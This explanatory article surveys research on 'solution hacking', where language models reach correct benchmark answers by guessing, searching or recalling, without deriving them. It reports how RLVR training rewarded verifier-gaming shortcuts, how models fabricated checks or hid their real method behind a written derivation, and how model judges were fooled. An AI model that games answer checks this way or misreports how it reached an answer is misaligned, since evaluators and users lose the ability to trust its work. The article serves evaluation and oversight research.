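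These measures deal with luck and, at first, with recall. They work less well against a solver who guesses a formula from small cases. An item might ask how many squares of all sizes a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells contains. The answer, 333,833,500, is impossible to guess. But a solver can count the squares in grids of side 1, 2, 3 and 4, get 1, 5, 14 and 30, notice that each step adds the next square number, and add up the first thousand squares. This gives the same answer as deriving the sum from the fact that a square of side k fits into the grid in (1001 − k)² positions.

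The model that solved the round-trip problem also reached an answer far too large to guess, using a formula it had tested only on small cases.

FrontierMath's reviewers try to exclude problems that can be solved with such tricks, but they can only do so if they foresee the tricks. Besiroglu and colleagues also gave the models a Python environment for testing hypotheses and checking intermediate results. Mathematicians work this way too, and it makes for a fairer test of what a model can achieve, but it also makes small cases very easy to try.

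The protection against recall is also limited. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. According to the conflict-of-interest statement, it has access to the problems and solutions up to a certain version, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI held back. This access is not evidence that anyone trained a model on them, but an outsider who sees only the score would have to trust that no one did.

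### Altered versions of a problem

Changing 12 to 11 in the quadratic made the two solvers give different answers, so a grader could tell them apart without reading their work. This is consistent with the argument from the two premises, which is about solutions with the same answer.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a dataset of school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem. In the simple version, the original method still works. In the hard version, a small edit makes that method fail, and the solver needs a more difficult one. Both versions have different answers from the original, so repeating a memorised answer fails.

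Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, all by now old. These are five of them.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath solved 53 of the training problems in their original form but only 12 in the simple version. It solved 6 of the test problems in their original form and 9 in the simple version. A model that had learned general methods should not lose most of its score on just the problems that were available for training, so memorisation is by far the most likely explanation.

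But this is evidence about the 53 problems as a group. MetaMath must have gone from right to wrong on at least 41 of them, and the scores don't show which of the original solutions skipped the reasoning. MetaMath may have derived some of the answers properly and then made mistakes with the altered numbers.

The drops on the hard versions are more difficult to interpret because Huang and colleagues made those problems harder on purpose. A model that had derived every original answer would lose points too. (The drops in their abstract, 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini, are from the simple version to the hard one. From the original they are 15.8 and 14.3.) The researchers had to read solutions to separate the causes. They inspected 20 errors per model and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's (roughly eight) and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (roughly five) to memorised methods or assumptions.

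One of Claude's errors was on a problem about ten people at a round table. In the original version, three people are chosen at random, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three also present in a random order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Only two of the six possible orders put the middle person second, so the probability falls to 1/36. Claude treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It answered correctly in half of its 20 attempts, so a single attempt would not have reliably shown whether it could solve the problem.

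An error by o1-mini shows why a wrong answer on an altered item is not a verdict on the reasoning. The problem asks for the smallest whole number n such that

floor(n²/9) − floor(n/3)² = 2.

The answer is 10. The original problem used 4 and 2 instead of 9 and 3 and asked for all solutions. o1-mini found that 10 and 13 both work and gave both. It lost the mark because it answered the original question, not because it skipped the mathematics.

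A model that searches for the answer can also pass every altered version of a problem. Huang and colleagues didn't let models run code, because they found that a brute-force program solved many of the problems trivially. Some of the hard versions use numbers too large for brute force, but a model can still generalize from small cases. If a shortcut gives the correct answer on every version, comparing answers can't reveal it, just as it can't on a single problem.

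### Grading the proof

Another way out is to give up the premise that only the answer counts, and grade the reasoning as well. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, did this for olympiad-level inequalities in a benchmark called IneqMath. Proofs in ordinary language are hard for a program to grade, so the benchmark asks for something short instead, either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions. One of the training problems asks for the largest C such that, for all real numbers a, b and c,

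√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C.

Extreme values often occur when all the variables are equal. A solver who assumes this and tries a = b = c = ½ gets 3/√2, about 2.12, which is the correct answer. This shows that C can't be larger than 3/√2, but it doesn't prove that the inequality holds for other values of a, b and c.

Sheng and colleagues' reference solution uses a theorem called Minkowski's inequality. There is also a shorter proof. For any x and y, 2(x² + y²) − (x + y)² = (x − y)², which is never negative, so √(x² + y²) ≥ (x + y)/√2. Applying this to each root gives a total of at least

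(a + 1 − b + b + 1 − c + c + 1 − a)/√2 = 3/√2.

If the problem had asked for a proof that the left-hand side is at least 3/√2, stating the constant would have earned no credit. Turning it into a question with a short answer lets a program grade it, but also lets a solver get credit without proving the bound.

To catch faults that grading by final answer misses, Sheng and colleagues added four judges that read the steps. A solution passes only if its answer is right and no judge finds a fault. They compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions. Recall is the share of real faults that a judge caught.

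| Judge | Fault | Precision | Recall | Average share of solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy case | General conclusion from a few examples | 0.86 | 0.97 | 59.7% |
| Logical gap | Missing step or unsupported claim | 0.95 | 0.98 | 85.0% |
| Approximation | Decimals where the argument must be exact | 0.95 | 0.98 | 26.9% |
| Computation | Arithmetic mistake | 0.68 | 0.98 | 6.8% |

Across the models in the main comparison, average accuracy was 43.0% when only the final answer counted and 5.0% when the steps counted too. Grok 3 mini fell from 71.5% to 6.0%. OpenAI's o3 fell less, from 37.0% to 21.0%, so it scored well above Grok 3 mini when the steps counted, despite finding about half as many correct answers.

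False alarms from the weakest judge can't explain the drop, because that judge flagged only 6.8% of solutions. Most of the drop comes from logical gaps. But the 38-point average drop is not a rate of solution hacking, because a solution also fails if it uses the right ability but leaves out a routine justification, or if it contains an arithmetic slip. The models also date from 2025, and a length cap held some of them back. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 7.0% of the answers right under the cap, but in a later experiment on a sample of 40 problems, 43% of its solutions were sound throughout.

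*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between answers and reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models, and contrasts this with an earlier finding that it grew with model size. If this holds generally, accuracy has become a better guide to reasoning for those models, though researchers had to grade the reasoning to find this out.

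Grading proofs on a large scale is expensive. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* started with proof problems but went back to problems with final answers, because leading models judged proofs well but cost too much, and cheaper ones were either inaccurate or biased towards certain models. The standard for a correct proof also matters. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares model judges with human marks out of 7, and most judges' measured accuracy changes when a mark of 6 counts as correct as well as a 7.

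Formal proof avoids disputes over marks because the model writes in a language that a computer checks line by line, so an unproved assertion such as "the key inequality holds for general n" doesn't pass. *ProofGap* (2026) uses formal checking to compare how models do on single steps from written solutions with how they do on the full exercises. On exercises about integrals, five leading models proved between 72.5% and 92.5% of the single steps within eight attempts, but none proved more than 2.5% of the full exercises. Supplying everything except one step is useful for testing a particular ability, because it fixes what the solver has to do. But the solver then doesn't have to choose the lemmas or put the proof together, which is where these models mostly failed.

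Neither human marking nor a formal checker can establish whether the solver used the intended ability. Someone can formally prove that 3 and 4 are the roots of the quadratic by substituting them and citing the theorem that a quadratic has at most two roots. The proof is complete but contains none of the algebra that the problem's author may have wanted. This matters less for IneqMath, because nobody can check infinitely many real numbers one at a time. A valid proof therefore nearly always requires the kind of reasoning the problem is about.

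### Training on final answers

Developers use the same comparison of answers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the reference, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, a hack and a derivation with the same answer earn the same reward.

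A simple model shows what this could do. Suppose that on one kind of problem, a language model takes a shortcut with probability t and attempts a derivation otherwise. The shortcut gives the correct answer with probability p and the derivation with probability r. The average reward is

tp + (1 − t)r = r + t(p − r).

Deriving answers more often raises the reward whenever derivation is more likely than the shortcut to produce a correct answer. If the model can derive the answer to easy problems 95% of the time and its shortcut works 60% of the time, training should strengthen derivation. If it can derive only 5% of the answers to hard problems but find 20% with a shortcut such as search, training should strengthen search. This would fit the finding that models hack more on harder benchmarks, though other explanations would too.

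Ren and colleagues conjecture something similar, "without claiming causality". They point out that under such a reward, guessing and checking always beats giving up. That is true whenever a guess has any chance of being right, but training would favour guessing over derivation only if guessing also succeeded more often than derivation. They didn't train any models to test the idea, and they suggest a controlled experiment as the next step. Their comparison of successive model versions also complicates the idea, because the newer GPT and Gemini models hacked less than the older ones.

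### Sorting trains by their names

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a controlled experiment. In its task, a model reads descriptions of trains and their cars, some heading east and others west, and has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

The usual way to check a rule is to apply it to the trains in the problem and see whether it sorts them correctly. A model can pass this check without finding a rule if it just writes "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east" and so on. Helff and colleagues also found a version in which GPT-5 wrote something that looked like a rule but only listed individual cars by name.

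Their stricter check gives every train and car a new name before applying the rule. A rule like "has a red car" still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check but failed the stricter one.

On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano took 368 shortcuts, GPT-5 mini 83 at its highest reasoning effort, OLMo-3.1 32B 13, and GPT-5 4. Models that Helff and colleagues classed as not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o and the Ministral family, took none. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the training methods of OpenAI's models are only presumed, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took none. As GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort increased from low to medium to high, its shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 83, but the share of the hardest tasks it solved properly also rose, from 8% to 23%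 to 44%.

The training experiment is stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, with identical settings except for the check that determined the reward. They scored both copies on both checks, with a maximum reward of 10. In the copy trained with the ordinary check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept rising while the score on the stricter check, which uses new names, levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points. In the copy trained with the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero.

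So a reward that a shortcut can satisfy was enough to produce shortcuts, at least in one small model on one kind of puzzle. This doesn't show that training on mathematical answers produces solution hacking. A list of trains is an incorrect answer that a weak check accepts, much like a sorting function with hard-coded outputs, so a better check of the output alone could remove the incentive. But if two solutions to an equation both end in √2, no renaming or other test of the answer can distinguish them, so a reward that discourages the hack has to depend on the reasoning.

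### Rewarding the reasoning

Mang and colleagues trained models with a reward of that kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, listing what a sound solution has to do, such as prove a general claim instead of testing examples, or check that a divisor isn't zero. The researchers told Gemini to allow for any valid method, the same policy as that behind M(q). A second model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and this score replaced the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. Everything else about the training stayed the same: the starting model (Qwen3-4B-Base), about 9,000 problems and 200 training steps.

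Both trained models then attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Verified Pass@1024 is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both the correct answer and reasoning that Gemini judges sound. Standard Pass@1024 requires only the correct answer.

| | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pass@1024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@1024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
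| Difference | 31.2 points | 21.3 points |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

In a separate analysis of the two models' solutions, miracle steps fell by 71%, while unverified assumptions, many of which are also hacks, fell by only 22%. Harmless errors became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute this to the longer solutions that the rubric encouraged, since a model that writes out every step has more chances to make a slip. This increase is acceptable if the aim is to have models attempt the intended reasoning.

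The model with the rubric reward also found more correct answers, so the improvement in reasoning didn't reduce accuracy. But requiring only one of 1,024 attempts to pass is a lenient standard, and very different from how people use a model. The verified figures amount to about 8 and 19 of the 30 problems.

Gemini's rubrics also contain information about how to solve the problems, so the small model may have improved because it was in effect learning mathematics from a stronger one, and not only because the reward depended on its reasoning. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the reward model, and judged the final solutions. This overlap is less worrying because the researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained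 model.

A rubric score is still a proxy that a model can learn to satisfy. Among solutions with correct answers, 17.6% of those the reward model gave the full 10 points had faulty reasoning, compared with 98.2% of those it gave 0. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, warns that rewarding proofs only as right or wrong could reinforce "hallucinated rigor", meaning text that has the form of a proof but not the logic. Mang and colleagues' finer scale gives credit for partly sound work, but they did not update the reward model during training, so it may undervalue valid arguments that the model being trained finds as it improves.

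## Detecting solution hacking in the written solution

Scoring or rewarding a solution for its reasoning requires reading that reasoning. Experts can read a few hundred solutions, but the main study by Ren and colleagues contained 3,528. So they used language models to read the solutions and asked experts to label a sample to check how reliable the models' verdicts were.

### Building the panel of judges

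The first version, called the seed auditor, was a single judge. A computer scientist developed its instructions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and refined them on examples that people had reviewed. Gemini 3.1 Pro used these instructions to judge all solutions except its own, which Claude Opus 4.7 judged. For each solution, the judge analysed the essential steps, gave a verdict of "hack" or "clean", named the strategy and quoted the decisive passage. It was given the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer or whether the solution's answer was correct.

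Ren and colleagues then chose 300 solutions to olympiad and HLE problems, written by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the experts to read. A random sample might have contained too few hacks to learn from, so the researchers included many suspicious solutions. The seed auditor had flagged 107 of the 300 and passed 193. The researchers shuffled the solutions and hid the auditor's verdicts. Each solution went to one expert with a PhD in the subject, who labelled it as hacked or clean, named the strategy, and later went back over the label to correct mistakes.

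The researchers used 180 of the labelled solutions to improve the instructions and kept 120 for a single final test. Several new rules came from cases where the auditor and the expert disagreed. A solution is not clean if it breaks off before the end, or if it fails its own check and dismisses the failure with "the discrepancy is likely rounding". Citing an equation from a paper, such as "Eq. (12)", doesn't count as deriving it.

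The final detection method is a majority vote of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, partly because the three differ in strictness. On a shared sample of 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. GPT-5.2 flagged 73% under the strictest rules, so it uses an earlier version of the instructions.

No model judges its own solutions. When a panel member wrote the solution, the other two vote and flag it only if both agree. Agreement with the experts is 75.4% under this rule and would be 77.7% if the models also judged themselves. Ren and colleagues tried replacing the excluded model with a weaker one, DeepSeek-V3.2, but agreement fell to 72.7%.

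### Agreement with the experts

The panel's 75.4% agreement was almost the same on the solutions used to write the rules (75.7%) and on those held back (75.0%), so the rules were not just fitted to particular cases. The panel found 61.2% of the hacks that the experts had identified, and it wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. (The published counts add up to 293 solutions, seven fewer than the experts labelled.)

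Ren and colleagues give the results for each subject as percentages, which correspond to these whole numbers:

| | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked, according to the expert | 45 | 26 | 32 | 103 |
| Hacks that the panel flagged | 34 | 15 | 14 | 63 |
| Clean, according to the expert | 53 | 72 | 65 | 190 |
| Clean solutions that the panel flagged | 9 | 7 | 16 | 32 |
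| Panel's agreement with the experts | 79.6% | 81.6% | 64.9% | 75.4% |
| Agreement of a judge that passes everything | 54.1% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 64.8% |

An agreement rate can mean little when most solutions are clean. As the last row shows, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the experts 64.8% of the time, and in chemistry it would do slightly better than the panel. The panel's chemistry verdicts still carry some information, because it flagged 44% of the hacks and only 25% of the clean solutions. But the experts confirmed fewer than half of its chemistry flags (14 of 30), compared with 34 of 43 in mathematics, so a flag on a single chemistry solution is weak evidence of a hack.

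Judges are even worse at naming the strategy. Ren and colleagues compared the seed auditor's labels with the experts' on 67 solutions that both had called hacks. They chose the same strategy for 32 of them. The auditor put 45 in the residual class, "other shortcut", while the experts put 27 there.

The preprint used only one expert per solution, so it has no figure for how often two experts agree, and we can't tell how good the panel's 75.4% is. If two experts would agree on 90% of solutions, the panel is much less reliable than a second expert, but if they would agree on 75%, it is about as good as one.

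In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026), six annotators looked for errors in the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on which step contained the first error. Deciding whether a solution is a hack is arguably harder than deciding whether it contains an error, since the annotator also has to know what the problem was meant to test.

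### What the judges miss

Ren and colleagues found that when the seed auditor and the experts disagreed, the auditor tended to assess whether a text looked like a derivation, whereas the experts checked whether the solver had done the work.

In one mathematics solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that 987,643 was prime, but the number is 23² × 1867. Testing the 167 primes below its square root (about 994) in order would have revealed the factor 23 on the ninth try, so the model can't have carried out the check correctly. The expert did the arithmetic and found the factor, while the auditor accepted the claim.

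In chemistry and physics, the auditor mostly missed recalled compounds and asserted formulas that the model had written up to read like analysis.

Better instructions can solve only part of this problem. They can specify that citing an equation isn't deriving it, but to catch a hack in chemistry, a judge may have to calculate the metal content of several candidate compounds itself. Ren and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors in physics and chemistry to the judges' inability to redo such work, and suggest giving them tools and web access, though a calculator would be enough to check the false primality claim.

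The false flags occurred when the auditor misclassified honest mistakes as fabrication, standard approximations as unstated changes to the problem, and complete case-by-case arguments as brute force.

### Whether the reported rates are lower bounds

Ren and colleagues describe all their hack ratios as lower bounds, because in every subject the panel missed more hacks than it flagged by mistake. The margins are small, with 11 misses to 9 false flags in mathematics, 11 to 7 in physics and 18 to 16 in chemistry. The overall difference, 40 to 32, could easily arise by chance if both kinds of mistake were equally common.

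There is also a problem with the reasoning. Misses can come only from hacked solutions and false flags only from clean ones, so the balance between them depends on how many solutions are hacked. Let p be the true share of hacks. With the panel's measured error rates, the share it flags is

0.612p + 0.168(1 − p).

This is less than p only if the misses outnumber the false flags, that is, if

0.388p > 0.168(1 − p), or p > 0.168/0.556 ≈ 0.30.

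| True share of hacks | Share the panel would flag |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 50% | 39% |

With these error rates, the panel undercounts hacks when they make up more than about 30% of solutions and overcounts them when they make up less. Hacks made up 35.2% of the experts' sample, just above that threshold. At lower rates, a reported share of 21% could mean a true share of 10%. Both kinds of error in the table also shrink the differences between groups, so a true gap of 40 points would appear as 18.

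The threshold also differs by subject. Based on the counts, it is about 41% in mathematics, 19% in physics and 30% in chemistry, though each figure comes from few solutions.

But the measured error rates probably don't apply to all problems. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. If it had wrongly flagged 16.8% of clean solutions there too, it would have flagged about 16.8% of solutions even if none were hacks. So its false-flag rate must be much lower on easy problems.

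It may also be lower on ordinary hard problems, because the researchers' sample included extra solutions that the seed auditor had flagged. Some of these were clean solutions that looked like hacks to a language model, so a panel of language models is likely to flag them too.

The physics figures for the seed auditor show how large this effect can be. In the sample of 100 physics solutions, the auditor flagged 28, of which 15 were hacks and 13 were clean. It passed 72, of which 12 were hacks and 60 were clean. Its false-flag rate was therefore 13 out of 73, or 18%. But it flagged only about 13% of all the physics solutions by the same three models. In 100 typical solutions, it would flag about 7 hacks and 6 clean solutions, and pass about 14.5 hacks and 72.5 clean ones. The false-flag rate falls to 6 out of 78.5, or 8%, but the share of hacks that the auditor catches also falls, from 56%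 to 32%. As a result, it undercounts hacks badly, flagging 13 solutions when about 21.5 are hacks.

This is the stratified correction that Ren and colleagues use in their appendix. They write it as

estimated hack ratio = PPV × f + miss × (1 − f),

where f is the share of solutions that the auditor flags, PPV is the share of flagged solutions that the experts call hacks, and miss is the share of passed solutions that they call hacks. The method is sound because the researchers sampled by the auditor's verdict, so within each of the two groups the experts saw a fair selection.

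| Subject | Flagged by the seed auditor | Corrected, as published | Corrected, from the published rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 31% | about 37% | 33% |
| Physics | about 13% | about 22% | 22% |
| Chemistry | about 21% | about 38% | 33% |

The last column shows the results of applying the formula to the preprint's PPV and miss rates for each subject. Only the physics result matches the published figure. Ren and colleagues may have used separate rates for each model, but the correction raises the estimate for every subject in both the published and recalculated figures.

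The correction is better evidence for an undercount than the panel's error counts are, but it has two weaknesses. First, it applies to the seed auditor, not to the panel that produced the main results. The preprint gives no corrected estimate for the panel, which flags different solutions. Second, much of the increase depends on a few expert labels. In physics, 12 of the 72 passed solutions were labeled hacks, each by a single expert. If 5 of those 12 labels were wrong, the corrected ratio would be about 15% instead of 22%, barely above what the auditor flagged.

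The voting rule also differs between the experts' sample and most models in the main study. The sample contained only solutions by the three panel members, so two judges voted on each and both had to agree. For the other eight models, all three judges vote and any two are enough to flag a solution. This majority rule flags every solution that a given pair of judges would flag together, and some others. It should therefore miss fewer hacks and raise more false flags, but nobody has measured by how much on those models' solutions.

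The panel probably undercounts hacks on hard problems, but the term "lower bound" implies a certainty that the evidence doesn't support, especially for ratios well below 30%.

### Judges who know the answer

The study by Yeadon and colleagues shows why Ren and colleagues were wise to hide the reference answer from their judges. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from HLE in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions. Physicists annotated 174 of them, and two language models debated the errors in all 237. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 130 solutions had a correct answer and no false steps, 24 had a correct answer but contained a false step, and 83 had a wrong answer.

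Eight models, one of which had also written solutions, then looked for the first false step in each solution. They did this once without the reference answer and once with it, when they were told it was known to be correct. Yeadon and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. Guessing gives 50%. Providing the reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%.

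The judges caught more errors only in solutions with wrong answers, where they flagged 30 percentage points more. Among the 24 solutions with a correct answer but a false step, they flagged 8 points fewer, although the margin of error ranges from 20 points fewer to 3 points more. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 88.8% on the same measure, better than the average judge, without detecting any of those 24.

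The researchers then left the solutions unchanged and gave seven of the judges a false reference answer. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they presented each solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The judges flagged these solutions at a rate 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a judge with no reference answer had found the step where the solution first went wrong. The judges passed the solution in 98 of these cases when given the false answer, and in 2 when given the true one.

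The judges also flagged more sound solutions when given a false reference answer. Across 50 sound solutions, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the new flags the judges blamed a step in the middle of the solution. Even Claude Fable 5, the most accurate judge without a reference answer, was affected. The share of wrong-answer solutions it flagged fell from 83% to 19% when the false reference answer matched the solution's answer.

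These experiments don't measure solution hacking directly. Yeadon and colleagues count only false statements as errors, not omitted proofs or plausible but unsupported claims. A solution would pass if it included, without proof, the true claim that a rope of zero natural length hangs in a parabola. Some of the 130 solutions without false steps may therefore be hacks.

Few of the 24 faulty solutions with correct answers would count as hacks, since the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two. In one of these, the model had to count how many solutions of a physical equation, called eigenvalues, lie below 14. It wrongly claimed that two of them were equal, but its count was right because both (about 11.79 and 11.85) are below 14. In the other 22 solutions, the errors were in side remarks, in attempts the model abandoned or repaired, or in calculations that didn't affect the result.

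### Judges who work out the answer

Hiding the reference answer doesn't help if the judge can solve the problem itself. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,001 solutions to school mathematics problems, each with a valid answer but flawed reasoning. They made most of them by taking a sound solution and removing an essential step, shuffling the steps, or removing from the question a fact that the solution used. For the rest, they had a language model write circular arguments that just assert the answer.

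Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but OpenAI's o1 detected only 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, 83.4%. When both the answer and the reasoning were wrong, every model gave a lower grade at least 97.4% of the time.

One of the circular solutions resembles answer guessing. In the problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the student must find the number of trucks. The solution gives the answer as 20 and justifies it with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and the fact that 20 plus its double is 60. This checks the answer without deriving it. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with the reasoning behind t + 2t = 60, although the solution never sets up that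 equation.

The models scored lowest on detecting missing steps, the flaw closest to solution hacking. In one example, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1's response mentioned the gap but attributed it to the student doing the subtraction mentally. Many teachers would excuse the omission, so these scores partly reflect how strict a grader is.

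Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people, who noticed 74.5% of the flaws and solved 80.8% of the problems, so judging was only slightly harder for them than solving. Their score isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, because people had only grade-school problems and the models also had harder ones. People were close to chance on missing steps too.

To test whether the answer itself swayed the verdict, the researchers intervened in four models whose internal workings they could access. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to the answer. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the altered answer, then inserted that activity while the model processed the original solution. This reversed 52% to 86% of the verdicts, depending on the model, even though the written reasoning was the same.

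The reversals show that the answer has a large effect on a verdict that is supposed to be about the steps. They don't show that the models had now found the flaw in the reasoning, because a wrong answer is reason enough to reject a solution.

When a judge of hacks can solve a problem, a correct answer may make it too lenient. On the hardest HLE problems, it often can't find the answer, which removes that bias, but it may also be unable to check the steps.

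### Faulty reference answers

The panel never sees the reference answer, but accuracy and DAA both depend on it. If the reference is wrong, a model gets credit for reproducing the published mistake and none for a sound derivation.

While labelling solutions, Ren and colleagues' experts found that about 3% of the problems had either a wrong reference answer or conditions that no answer could satisfy. The auditor flagged clean solutions to two of these problems, because a model struggling with an impossible problem can look as if it is making excuses.

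Yeadon and colleagues found many more faults when they closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions. Sixteen had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer used 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model could be marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound.

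Both figures may be accurate, since the 3% covers three subjects and includes olympiad problems. But if the figure is close to 16% for HLE physics in general, small differences between models' scores in that subject mean little until someone corrects the answers.

### Reasoning that the judge doesn't see

Even a perfect judge of the written solution can miss solution hacking that happens in hidden reasoning. Many models reason before they write the solution, and their developers often publish only a summary of that reasoning or nothing at all. A model could find a root of x⁴ − x² − 2 = 0 by bisection in its hidden reasoning and then write a derivation that starts by substituting y = x².

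If that derivation is complete, the solution is clean, just as it is when a solver recalls an answer and then proves it. But a tester can't tell from the solution whether the model would have found the answer by algebra.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, even on ordinary questions. They asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models argued plausibly for "yes" both times or "no" both times, which suggests that a preference for one word decided the answer. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% for one model in use at the time, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues also found models using subtly illogical steps to make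 speculative answers to hard mathematics problems look proven.

One way to test whether a model's reasoning produced its answer is to cut the reasoning short. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, stop the reasoning at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record how often the answer earns the reward. If the model can already give the rewarded answer near the start, the rest of the reasoning probably didn't produce it. They combine the results into one score, which is high when the model can earn the reward early in its reasoning.

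They tested the method on models that they had trained to exploit planted loopholes, such as a correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. In one example, the model had to count the triangles with three different side lengths among the corners of a cube. Its reasoning arrived at 16 − 36 = −20, called this incorrect, and announced that the right number was 24. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the model could already answer 24. (The derivation takes one line: such a triangle contains one of the cube's 4 long diagonals and any of the 6 other corners, and 4 × 6 = 24.)

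In one mathematics experiment, the truncation method scored close to 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with about 0.7 for a language model that read the whole reasoning. But Wang and colleagues knew the loophole and had trained the models to use it, so the method may do less well on ordinary shortcuts.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied truncation to ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut off two models' reasoning at eleven points, forced an answer at each point, and recorded how often it matched the final answer. They then had another model count the flaws in each solution, and compared solutions that settled on an answer early with those that settled gradually.

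| Benchmark | Flaws per solution, early commitment | Flaws per solution, gradual commitment |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Early commitment was associated with more flaws on all four benchmarks, but the difference was large only on CSQA. Among correct CSQA answers, using a slightly different cut-off, 12.5% of those with early commitment contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others. For science questions, which are closest to the problems Ren and colleagues audited, the difference is too small to identify individual hacks.

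Truncation also detects some shortcuts better than others. It should catch a model that recalls the answer at once and then argues for it. But a model that searches by bisection doesn't know the answer until late in its reasoning, so its truncation results look like those of a genuine derivation. This is consistent with *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), which finds that on puzzles with several valid solutions, models commit to one gradually over much of their reasoning, with a jump when they first try out a value.

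Cutting the reasoning short would also miss a guess made at the very end, because it would show no early commitment to an answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes a competition problem on which a Qwen2.5 model wrote relevant-looking reasoning that made no progress, and then gave the answer 80. A close reader could see that the answer didn't follow from anything before it. It was probably a lucky guess, made easier because such problems usually have whole-number answers.

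Outsiders can't read the full hidden reasoning of most leading models or cut it short. Sun and colleagues, for example, had to work from summaries when they analysed how closed models graded. An audit of the visible solution therefore can't distinguish a model that takes fewer shortcuts from one that has become better at leaving them out of its final text.

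## How often it occurs and what happens when shortcuts are forbidden

Ren and colleagues had their panel of judges read 3,528 solutions to contest and HLE problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They say eleven models wrote these solutions under a prompt that asked for full reasoning and didn't mention shortcuts. As a control, the panel also read 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. It flagged 2.2% of solutions for the easy problems, 28.3% for the contest problems and 37.4% for the HLE problems.

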